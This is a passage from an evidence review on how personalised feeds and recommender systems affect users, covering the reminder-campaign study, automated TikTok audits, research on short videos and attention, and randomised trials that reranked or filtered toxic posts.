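Luo, Yao and Zhang compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, which was one short clip, against 2.3% of the controls. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many treated users who never got a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they raised late-night use by 93% among the people who received one because of the campaign.

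Late-night use remained higher after the bonus ended. Calculated week by week, the increase was 13.8% in the campaign week, 6.9% in the following week and 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the reminders accidentally helped correct this. The campaign showed these users a celebrity video they would not otherwise have seen. When they responded well, the system started recommending more videos of related kinds.

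Their explanation for why the system hadn't learned this earlier is the inaction zone. Let m be the system's estimate of a user's preference for a type of content, θ the true preference, and w the weight that new evidence receives. In their model, the system changes its recommendations only if

w × |θ − m| > threshold

The threshold represents the cost of retraining and other reasons why platforms don't react to every small signal. Suppose the true preference is 0.9, the estimate is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. The system rarely shows this content, so ordinary use provides little evidence and w might be 0.1. The result is 0.04, and nothing changes. A campaign that puts the content in front of the user might raise w to 0.5. The result is then 0.2, which is over the threshold, and the estimate moves to 0.7. It stays there when the campaign ends. (The weights and the threshold here are invented,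 and the real platform's threshold is unknown.)

The effect lasted for weeks, and the whole mix of recommended videos shifted. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that people responded because it was novel to have a film star tell them to go to sleep. Novelty should have made them respond mainly to the reminders themselves, and the effect should have worn off quickly. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4% in relative terms. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment.

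The reminders might also have worked as advertisements that increased people's appetite for celebrities. To test this, Luo, Yao and Zhang split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user watches

Advertising should have raised the second part most for content related to celebrities. The second part rose in almost every category, but the increases had no clear relation to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the system had probably also become better at choosing particular videos within each category. They can't rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the platform in general, although viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, stayed the same.

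The evidence that the system learned is good but indirect, because it comes from the system's recommendations and not its internal estimates. The theory also predicts the largest change among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The averages fit this prediction, but they support it only weakly because the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

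The users may have changed too. Late-night use was still higher after the difference in total use had become undetectable, so perhaps some people had got used to a later bedtime. That would be a lasting change in their behaviour, though not necessarily in their interests. Because the platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, later hours alone could have altered the mix of videos somewhat.

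### Do choices become narrower?

If the system keeps offering more of what a user has already chosen, we might expect the user's choices to narrow over time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with eight recommendation methods, using records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. Simulated users sometimes followed a recommendation and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated years.

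In the simulations, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more diverse consumption at the end of the two years than those who relied less. The difference was large for music and small for shopping. At any fixed level of reliance, however, individual diversity fell throughout the two years, with no initial rise. Heavier reliance gave users a more diverse starting point, but didn't prevent the decline.

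Diversity also fell among users who never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the options came from the items they had consumed most often and another 40% from generally popular items. This built in some repetition, which probably explains the fall.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which here shows how unevenly a person's consumption is spread over the items they have consumed at least once. Someone who plays only three artists, but plays them equally often, would count as perfectly diverse, so the measure can't show whether a person is losing interest in unfamiliar things.

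On the Amazon data, several methods directed more and more of the whole population's purchases to the same popular items. With one of them, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. This doesn't necessarily mean that individual shoppers' interests narrowed, because a shopper can buy the same coffee as everyone else without losing interest in other things.

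### A changed user or a better-informed system

Researchers can isolate what a recommender system does by replacing the user with software. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that followed a fixed script and so had no tastes that could change. They assigned each account a topic, either cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest. For sports betting, 89 of the 200 videos were on the topic, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything.

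Kaplan and colleagues then copied these accounts and had the copies object to the topic for another 200 videos. Some copies skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested", an option that TikTok hides in the share menu or behind a long press. In a first test with cooking, both methods worked. Cooking made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and under 5% for those that used the button.

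In the last stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching every video on the topic, while otherwise identical accounts kept objecting. The topic counted as having returned if an account that stopped objecting got significantly more of it than its twin. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 when they had used the button. The audit therefore shows that renewed watching can outweigh an earlier objection, more easily if the objection consisted only of skipping. It doesn't show that unwanted topics return without renewed watching. A person trying to avoid betting videos might not have the same experience after watching one or two of them.

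With a real person, the same return of betting videos might look like renewed interest in gambling. Neither the person's total viewing nor the share of recommended videos they watch is enough to tell whether their interest has returned. That share can rise because the person has become more interested in the topic or because the system has become better at picking videos about it. Luo, Yao and Zhang suspect that the system became better at this on the Chinese platform.

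To tell whether a user's interest has changed or the recommender has only learned more about it, researchers would have to show the user videos that the recommender didn't choose. They could show 50 furniture clips in January and another 50 in April, both drawn at random from the same collection. If the user watches 10 each time, while furniture viewing in the ordinary feed has tripled, the system has probably learned more about an interest that stayed the same. If the user watches 10 in January and 20 in April, the interest has probably grown, although researchers would still need a control group to show that the feed was the reason.

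A user and a recommender system could both change, but the user can be worse off even if only the system has changed. For example, someone whose feed has become better at guessing what they like may stay up an hour later every night. They would be tired and perhaps irritable, but once they had caught up on sleep, novels and quiet evenings might hold their attention as well as before.

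## Evidence on attention

Psychologists use the word "attention" for several abilities, which can change separately. Most studies of short videos have tested abilities that differ from those used to read a novel, so they don't directly test whether the feed has damaged the attention of someone who gives up on a novel after a year of scrolling.

### Several things called attention

Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, measured it with a five-minute test in which people watch a stream of pictures. They are supposed to press a key when they see a city, which is 90% of the time, but not when they see a mountain. Someone whose mind wanders will miss cities and press for mountains.

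Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress an automatic response. In the Stroop test, for example, a person might see the word "red" in blue and have to name the colour instead of reading the word. Task switching is the ability to change from one set of rules to another, such as from judging whether numbers are odd to judging whether they are large. Researchers also often ask people how well they have been concentrating.

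If a feed raises the level of stimulation a person expects, a slow task will feel duller and their mind should wander more. Swiping away every dull clip is also practice in giving up quickly, which might make it harder to resist the phone. It is less clear why using a feed would slow anyone down on a Stroop test, which involves naming the colour a word is printed in, so a person could do as well as ever on the test and still find novels hard to read. Self-reports are closer to what people worry about, but a bad night's sleep or a news story about TikTok and attention spans can change them. Boredom and patience also affect whether someone finishes a chapter, though researchers usually measure them separately from attention.

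"Attention" can also mean how long a topic stays popular with the public. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues for an experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, cites a 2019 paper by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues as evidence that short videos harm users' attention spans. But that paper is about how quickly hashtags and other public topics rise and fall, so it can't show this. If twice as many topics compete for the same front page, each will stay there half as long on average, even if every reader concentrates as well as before. A ranking algorithm could also speed up the turnover without changing anyone's ability to concentrate.

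### The short-video meta-analysis

Most research in this area is on whether people who watch more short videos have poorer attention. Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, reviewed 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control (−0.41). On average, someone whose use is one standard deviation above the mean would be 0.38 standard deviations below the mean in attention, or better than about 35% of people.

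The evidence on attention is more limited than the number of participants suggests. Nguyen and colleagues based their overall figure for cognition, −0.34, on only 14 studies. They found weak links with memory and language and none with reasoning, though few studies measured these three abilities.

In the review, 87% of the studies were correlational and 13% compared groups. Most were cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured each person's viewing and attention at one point in time. Such data would look the same if short videos weakened attention, if people who struggle to concentrate preferred short videos, or if stress and poor sleep caused both. Combining many studies reduces random error but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Only about half the studies adjusted for any other differences between people, usually age and gender, and about 10% adjusted for general social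 media use.

The way researchers measure use may also inflate the correlation. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels*, reports that studies using addiction scales found stronger links with poor outcomes than studies that measured time spent. Addiction scales ask about losing control over viewing, which is close to what psychologists mean by poor inhibitory control, so some of the correlation may come from measuring the same trait twice.

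In *Taming the endless scroll*, Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found much the same problems. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 studies and very low in the other 30. None of the studies used logs of what people had watched. In one survey of Chinese primary school pupils, children's attention problems were linked slightly more strongly to their parents' heavy viewing (coefficient −0.092) than to their own (−0.071). Parents' viewing can't affect a child through the child's own feed, so something else about these households probably matters, such as later bedtimes or less conversation.

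The association between short-video use and attention persists with better measurement. *Use it or Lose it* reports a study of 385 people that measured short-video use and sustained attention both objectively and by self-report. Three of the four pairings of a use measure with an attention measure showed a significant link. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, a cross-sectional study of medical students, found lower attention control among those who watched more often, but no significant link between attention control and how long they watched. Frequent viewing might do more harm than long sessions, or easily distracted people might watch more often.

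### The Douyin experiments

Random assignment can show which way causation runs. Qianyun Gao, Yu Gao, Juanjuan Meng and Shizhe Yu have run two experiments that come close to isolating the effect of personalisation. In each, one group used Douyin as usual, one logged out and could watch only as guests, and one stopped using Douyin. Logging out was meant to end personalised recommendations while keeping the short clips and endless scrolling.

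The first experiment ran from 31 May to 26 June 2022 with about 75 people in each group, according to its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022). Participants came from the general population and from universities. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, an early abstract, reports the results without effect sizes. Compared with the control group, people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less after the intervention, had a lower opinion of it and rated their own efficiency at work or study more highly. People who had quit the app showed no significant change in use afterwards and, to the researchers' surprise, had worse mental health. Cognitive ability did not change in either group.

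This last result is weak evidence that attention stayed the same. With 75 people per group, an effect must be about 0.46 SD or larger for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for starting scores would help, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. The researchers also combined attention with working memory and Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, in one index of "general intelligence". If the three counted equally, a change of 0.3 SD in attention alone would move the index by at most about 0.17 SD, which the experiment could easily have missed.

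The gain in self-rated efficiency is also hard to interpret. The participants knew what they had given up, and someone who has made an effort to use Douyin differently may expect to work better. The participants might also have worked better because they spent less time on the app. If that were the whole explanation, we might expect people who quit Douyin to gain at least as much, but the abstract reports no such gain for them. Those who quit could, however, have spent the time they saved on other video apps.

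The second experiment ran from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025 and was larger, with better measures. Its trial registry entry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), gives a target of 750 people, or 250 per group. That sample would lower the smallest effect that a simple comparison could reliably detect to about 0.25 SD. Participants were adults who had used Douyin in the past 30 days and watched short videos mainly on a phone.

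Gao and colleagues planned to check compliance with a program that would read the online status of each participant's account eight times a day, and with screen-time summaries that participants would upload every Sunday. People in the two treated groups would earn an extra 10 yuan for each week they kept to the rules. All participants would take a Stroop test and Raven's matrices before and after the four-week treatment period. Every week they would also rate, from 1 to 10, how hard they had found it to focus on what they were doing. The weekly surveys would continue for four weeks after the treatment.

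The registry entry, last updated on 17 January 2025, lists no results. Once available, the results for the Stroop test and the weekly focus question will be better evidence on attention than the planned summary scores. The index of "cognitive competence" combines the two tests with self-rated efficiency, so it could rise just because people think they are working better. A separate well-being index combines the focus question with loneliness, stress and sleep. The researchers registered both experiments after the treatment had ended, so readers can be less sure that they chose the outcomes without seeing any data.

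Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of personalisation. A person who logs out also loses the ability to like, comment and follow, and may find the app annoying to use. A guest feed could still adapt somewhat if the app uses data from the phone itself.

*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week field experiment with 612 people on TikTok's personalisation in the European Union. The experiment focused on mental health, problematic use and political polarisation, so it adds little evidence on attention.

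### Blocking mobile internet

The best experimental evidence that attention can improve comes from a trial that blocked all internet access on participants' phones, not just recommendation algorithms. Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked access for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. A randomly chosen half started immediately, and the others started two weeks later.

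In the group that started immediately, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. The table shows average scores on the test with cities and mountains. A higher score means people told the two apart more accurately.

| Group | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1–2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked in weeks 3–4 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group improved while its phones were offline. The second group did not improve while it waited, so practice at the test is unlikely to explain the gains. The gains were 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations of individual people's changes, so they are not directly comparable with effects measured against the usual spread between people. Castelo and colleagues say the improvement was as large as about ten years of age-related decline. In the first two weeks, 59% of the people whose phones were offline improved,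 compared with 46% of those still waiting.

There are several reasons for caution. Only 244 people had complete results on this test, and those who finished the study had started with better attention and mental health than those who dropped out. At the start, 83% of participants were keen to reduce their phone use, and they knew the study was about phones and well-being. People can't just report a higher score on an objective test, but they can try harder at it.

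Compliance was also poor, with only 119 of the 467 participants keeping the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. If the block itself improved attention, these people should have gained much more than the rest. But with both groups pooled, the improvement was 0.26 SD among those who complied and 0.23 SD among everyone who completed the study. Castelo and colleagues conclude that a partial reduction may be enough. Part of the gain may instead have come from expectation or effort, which would not depend on keeping the block on.

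It is also unclear how the block would have improved attention. The researchers tested five possible routes: more time offline, less media, more social connection, better self-control and more sleep. These helped explain the improvements in mood and mental health, but none explained the improvement in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that people with fewer distractions may get more practice at focusing, or that other activities become more rewarding compared with the phone. The second idea resembles a falling reference point, but the trial did not test it.

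Recommendation algorithms may have had little to do with these results, because the block removed news, email, maps, games and most notifications as well as personalised feeds. The first group's attention score did not fall significantly in the two weeks after the block ended, but its screen time was still 49 minutes a day lower than at the start, so this is not good evidence of a lasting change.

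### Laboratory and longitudinal studies

Laboratory experiments can control what people watch, though only for a short time. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* randomly assigned 72 people to watch 30 minutes of TikTok-style videos, a documentary or nothing. They then did a task in which a cue indicated which rule to apply next. People normally switch rules more easily if the cue comes early enough for them to prepare. The documentary and no-video groups showed this benefit, while the short-video group made less use of the cue.

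This result suggests that short videos can temporarily affect one part of task switching. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and with about 24 people per group, the result could easily be due to chance. A documentary also differs from a set of short clips in pace, how often the subject changes and whether the viewer has to swipe. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning.

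*Understanding the Effects of Short-Form Videos on Sustained Attention* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2024) combined a cross-sectional study with a longer experiment. According to Nguyen and colleagues, heavier users had poorer sustained attention in the cross-sectional study, but watching short videos produced no significant change in the experiment. We would expect this pattern if distractible people were drawn to short videos, but we might also see it if the videos caused harm that the experiment was too small or too brief to detect.

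Other studies follow people without changing what they watch. Researchers measure viewing and attention several times, then test whether viewing at one time predicts attention at the next, after allowing for earlier attention. They can also test whether attention predicts later viewing. *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* reports a study of this kind that surveyed university students three times. Students who consumed more music through short videos tended to have lower attentional control later. Several of the reverse paths were also significant, which suggests that attention and viewing may each affect the other.

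Knowing which change came first doesn't establish cause. A stressful term might lead a student to watch more videos in October and concentrate less in December, even if the videos had no effect. The study's focus on music also makes it a narrow test of feeds in general. *Problematic TikTok use severity, self-control, and school engagement* (2025) covers a full year and 590 students at two Chinese universities, but it uses questionnaires about self-control and engagement with school, so it can't replace a year of repeated attention tests.

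### EEG and brain scans

Brain studies of short-video use are small and cross-sectional. Ebster and colleagues describe an EEG study of 29 Austrian students, of whom 14 said they watched more than four hours of short videos a day and 15 said they watched less than three. The students looked for rare circles among frequent triangles while EEG recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. The heavy users had a smaller P300, a response about 300 milliseconds after an unusual stimulus that researchers often use as a sign of attention.

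With groups this small, a difference has to be about 0.76 SD to reach statistical significance, so a study that finds a significant difference is likely to overestimate it. The students also reported their own viewing, and nobody measured their P300 before they became heavy users.

An MRI study of 111 Chinese students found that those with higher scores for short-video addiction had different grey matter volumes in the orbitofrontal cortex and cerebellum, but these differences don't measure attention. The study also linked its brain maps to 521 genes, but it used gene data from a reference atlas rather than from the students.

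PsyPost's *active short video use linked to altered attention and brain connectivity* reports a study that combined attention tests with brain scans of 115 people. Those who often liked and commented on videos were less ready to respond to sudden signals. Passive watching did not show this pattern to the same extent, and the study found no clear link between short videos and executive control, which handles conflicting information. These results fit poorly with the idea that watching a feed weakens every kind of attention.

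### Personalisation, format and time

Personalisation, short clips, endless scrolling and the total time spent could each affect attention. The experiments differ in which of these they changed.

| Comparison | Personalisation | Short clips and endless scrolling | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin as a guest or as usual (2022) | Off for guests | Same for both | Lower without personalisation | No change in cognitive ability |
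| No Douyin or Douyin as usual (2022) | No Douyin feed | No Douyin feed | No time on Douyin | No change in cognitive ability |
| Mobile internet off or on | No feeds on the phone | No feeds on the phone | Much less screen time | Better sustained attention |
| Short videos or a documentary | Not isolated | Clips or one long film | 30 minutes each | Less preparation for switching tasks |

Only the comparison with Douyin guests comes close to isolating personalisation. It found no change in ability, but it included too few people to rule out a modest one. The improvement after blocking mobile internet could have come from any of the four, or from something else on the phone. So there is some evidence that heavy phone use as a whole impairs sustained attention, at least among people who want to cut down, but very little evidence that personalisation does.

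Personalisation might still matter by making people watch for longer. An experiment that held viewing time constant would miss this effect, while one that let time vary could not show whether the choice of videos mattered in itself, so researchers need both comparisons. Gong (2025) registered a trial that could provide them, *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*. It divides roughly 900 undergraduates into four groups: one turns off algorithmic recommendations, one has a time limit, one does both and one carries on as usual. Comparing the two groups with a time limit would show what recommendations do when viewing time is similar, and comparing the two without a limit would include any effect of longer viewing. The planned outcomes include attention in class and final grades, which are closer to everyday concentration than a five-minute test.

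All four groups in that trial would still have short clips and endless scrolling. To test these separately, researchers could give everyone personalised recommendations but randomly vary video length and whether the feed stops after every 20 clips until the user chooses to continue.

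## Evidence on emotion

A feed could change how someone usually feels without harming their attention. The algorithm can be responsible for the change only if it shows people more upsetting posts than they would otherwise see.

### What feeds select

Milli and colleagues (2025) collected two feeds at the same time for each Twitter user in their study, one ranked by predicted engagement and one in reverse chronological order. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses their data, reports that the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts disparaging the other political side. Users did not necessarily say they preferred this content. Stray and colleagues cite the same study's finding that users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets the algorithm had recommended. Differences between people can't explain these results because each user had both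 feeds, but the ranked feed may still reflect what that user had clicked on before.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern on X, using accounts run by AI agents. The For You feed contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content than the chronological Following feed. These are relative increases, so if 5 of every 100 posts in the Following feed were toxic, about 7 of every 100 would be in the For You feed. The increase in toxic content was 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, with no significant change for right-leaning accounts. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison reflects the wider choice of posts as well as their order. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists a 2023 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues that also found more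 emotionally charged and toxic content in the platform's ranked timeline.

In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of the feeds of 715 American X users. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports that X's algorithm promotes posts that make people angry, and Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) reports that it promotes posts at odds with users' values. These articles almost certainly describe the same paper, because IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) attributes both findings to the same 715 people.

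Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. X tended to recommend posts that conflicted with those values, especially to Democrats. The researchers think this may happen because people argue with posts they dislike and the system learns from their replies. X's published weights, which count replies more than likes, fit this explanation.

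A post can conflict with someone's values without making them angry, as a barbecue recipe might for a vegetarian. Anger is a plausible reason for replying, but a questionnaire about values doesn't measure anger. The finding may also be out of date. According to IT之家, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X changed its algorithm after the results came out and now recommends about a tenth as much of this "ragebait".

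Users' own choices also matter. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) studied six months of records from about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews, covering every story that appeared in each person's feed and which ones the person opened. Some people consistently favoured negative stories more than others did, and the personalised feeds reflected these differences.

A gloomy reader may therefore have a gloomy feed because they have always picked bad news. Noh and Soroka point out that if the preference for negative stories is mostly a stable trait, a feed could satisfy it without changing it. They cite a 2020 study by Bachleda and colleagues, which found that people's scores on a test of this preference correlated with their scores three years later. Preferences could still have changed despite this correlation. The SmartNews records also cover only what people opened, not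 how they felt.

### Emotions while scrolling

The best-known experiment on the emotional content of feeds, published by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock in 2014, studied 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Facebook left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some posts containing negative words for another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The experiment caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had not asked these users for consent.

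The largest effect was about 0.02 SD, which Facebook could detect only because the experiment was so large. The experiment also relied on word counts, which are a poor measure of mood. Someone who has just read five birthday messages may write "happy" without feeling any happier.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,256 people about their emotions while a browser extension reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved these posts up for some participants and down for others. Seeing more of these posts caused an immediate increase in anger and sadness. The reordering also changed how warmly participants felt toward the other party, by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale according to Stray and colleagues.

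This is good evidence that hostile posts affect people while they are reading them, because the people who saw more of them were chosen at random. But a rating given while scrolling measures a momentary reaction, not a person's usual mood.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The trial that Stray and colleagues ran around the same election lasted much longer and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. Each time a participant opened one of these sites on a desktop computer, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay, so a slower page can't explain any difference between the groups.

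The table shows how each of the five alternative rankers affected hostility between the parties, people's experiences on the platforms and their general well-being, in standard deviations. Lower numbers mean less hostility, worse experiences and lower well-being.

| Ranker | What it did | Hostility | Experiences | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
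| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
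| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

Only four of the fifteen results for individual rankers were statistically significant: the two largest reductions in hostility and the two largest declines in experiences. The overall results for hostility and experiences were also significant.

Stray and colleagues measured people's experiences on each platform they used by asking whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline in these experiences. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news can upset people, that posts contradicting someone's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Add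 News made people slightly less hostile to the other party, but it also made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use.

The well-being questions asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm and active, had woken up rested, and had found their days interesting. For all five rankers together, the 95% confidence interval (the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD. On a mood scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point in either direction. The ranker that placed toxic posts lower comes closest to what most people would call a calmer feed. It moved posts by an average of 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50, but had almost no effect on well-being.

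However, these changes affected only a small part of what people saw. Participants actively used the three sites in their desktop browsers for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, and the extension could not change anything on their phones. About half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. If effects grow in proportion to the share of use that changes, which nobody has shown, altering all of these people's feeds could affect well-being about ten times as much as the trial's limits suggest.

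By the final survey in mid-January, most people had used an altered feed for between three and four and a half months, although the extension ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The two rankers that only reordered posts started on 6 September, and the other three started in October.

The trial provides little evidence about momentary feelings. Stray and colleagues asked people inside the feed whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effect, but they received few answers, and the margin of error was about 35 times the estimate. Even if the alternative feeds reduced anger during scrolling as much as Piccardi's did, the answers would probably not have shown it.

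### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested a more drastic change with an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used Perspective, a Google tool that predicts what share of people would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything with a predicted share above a third. The posts below moved up to close the gap, so most people would not have known that anything was missing.

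The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a filter and 40% to a control condition. For half of the filter group, the filter also hid posts describing opponents as inferior or less than human. Half of the control group saw every post, while the extension hid posts at random for the other half, at roughly the same rate as the filters. Random hiding is a useful comparison because losing any posts might annoy people or make a feed feel emptier.

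The first wave of the trial ran from July 2024 until the American election in November, and the second from May to September 2025. The main results come from the 664 people, out of 1,394 enrolled, who had used the extension and completed the six-week survey. People in the filter group were about as likely as the controls to complete the survey.

The filter reduced toxic content to 0.05% of what the filter group saw, compared with 7.75% for the control group. But the filter group's mental health got worse relative to the control group's. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). On the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, this was about 0.7 points. The largest increases in depression symptoms were in trouble sleeping, feeling down and feeling like a failure.

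The filter also raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by 12.1 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone's symptoms rose by the average of 0.15 SD, we would expect a rise of only about 5 or 6 points. The effect may have been larger among people who were already near the cutoff for moderate symptoms, or chance may have exaggerated the 12.1-point estimate, which has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

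Hiding random posts had no such effect. Symptoms were 0.08 SD lower than among people who saw everything, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The toxicity filter raised symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with random hiding, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular. People in the filter group were also no more likely than the controls to report a change in their social media experience, so they were probably not reacting to the idea of being filtered.

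### Why losing toxic posts might hurt

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter, which hid toxic posts, made people lonelier. Someone who reads a cousin's rude post about a referee also learns that the cousin watched the match and is still furious about it. Hiding the post removes that contact along with the rudeness. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD in the filter group, the largest effect among the possible explanations they tested.

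The loneliness result is less certain than the main one. Only people in the second wave answered the loneliness questions both at the start and after six weeks, so the estimate comes from about 171 people. Those in the first wave answered them only at twelve weeks, when the difference between the groups was 0.07 SD and not significant. Combining the two waves gives an increase of 0.21 SD.

Some comparisons within the trial also fit the explanation. The filter raised symptoms more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from large accounts. It raised them by 0.17 SD among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD among heavy X users, but by only 0.01 SD among heavy Reddit users, who mostly read posts by topic. However, people were not randomly assigned to have more friends in their feeds, so these groups may differ in other ways.

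Politics may matter too. On all three platforms, far more of the toxic political posts favoured the user's own party than the other one. On Facebook, 48% favoured the user's party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest had no clear side. The filter therefore often hid posts that favoured the user's own party, although most people would expect it to protect them from opponents. The increase in symptoms was close to zero among political independents.

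The filter had no detectable effect on anger. The estimate was −0.03 SD, but it comes from about 171 people, so a change of 0.2 SD in either direction remains possible. This result is compatible with Piccardi's finding, because a person may feel angry when reading a hostile post and still report the same level of anger as before in a survey several weeks later.

Another possible explanation is that people had got used to a livelier feed and found the filtered one dull. If they adapted as fast as in the worked example, about 88% of such a loss would disappear within six weeks. But an analysis that estimated the two surveys separately found symptoms 0.17 SD higher at six weeks and still 0.13 SD higher at twelve. If the filter was still on, that is too persistent for adaptation at that speed, although slower adaptation could produce it. The twelve-week result would be evidence of a baseline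 shift only if the filter had been off for some time before the survey. It is also less precise, because fewer people answered.

### Why the two trials might differ

The clearest comparison is between the toxicity filter and the Challenge's ranker that lowered toxic posts.

| | Lowering toxic posts | Hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,400 with the ranker, 2,729 controls | 664 in total |
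| Time before the main survey | About four months | Six weeks |
| Main measure | Well-being | Symptoms of anxiety and depression |
| Effect | Well-being up 0.003 SD | Symptoms up 0.15 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two changes had the same effect, and a rise in symptoms were equivalent to an equal fall in well-being, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But chance could explain part of it, because small trials with significant results tend to overestimate effects. The true increase in symptoms could be 0.05 SD. On the other hand, the filter had similar effects in its two waves, only one of which took place during an election campaign.

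The ranker moved posts down instead of hiding them, so it may have preserved most of the contact that the filter removed. A user who keeps scrolling will still see a friend's angry post if it drops from third place to eighteenth. The ranker also raised posts with personal stories and compassion, which might have replaced some of the lost contact. This difference in contact seems the most promising explanation because it fits both the loneliness result and the ranker's lack of any effect, but neither trial tested it directly.

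The filter may also have changed more of what people saw. Its participants said they did 61% to 67% of their browsing of each platform on a desktop computer, whereas the Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use there. The filter's participants also reported using social media for an average of nearly two hours a day. If much of that was in the browser, they spent far longer with the filter than the Challenge's 8.5 minutes, though people often misjudge their own use.

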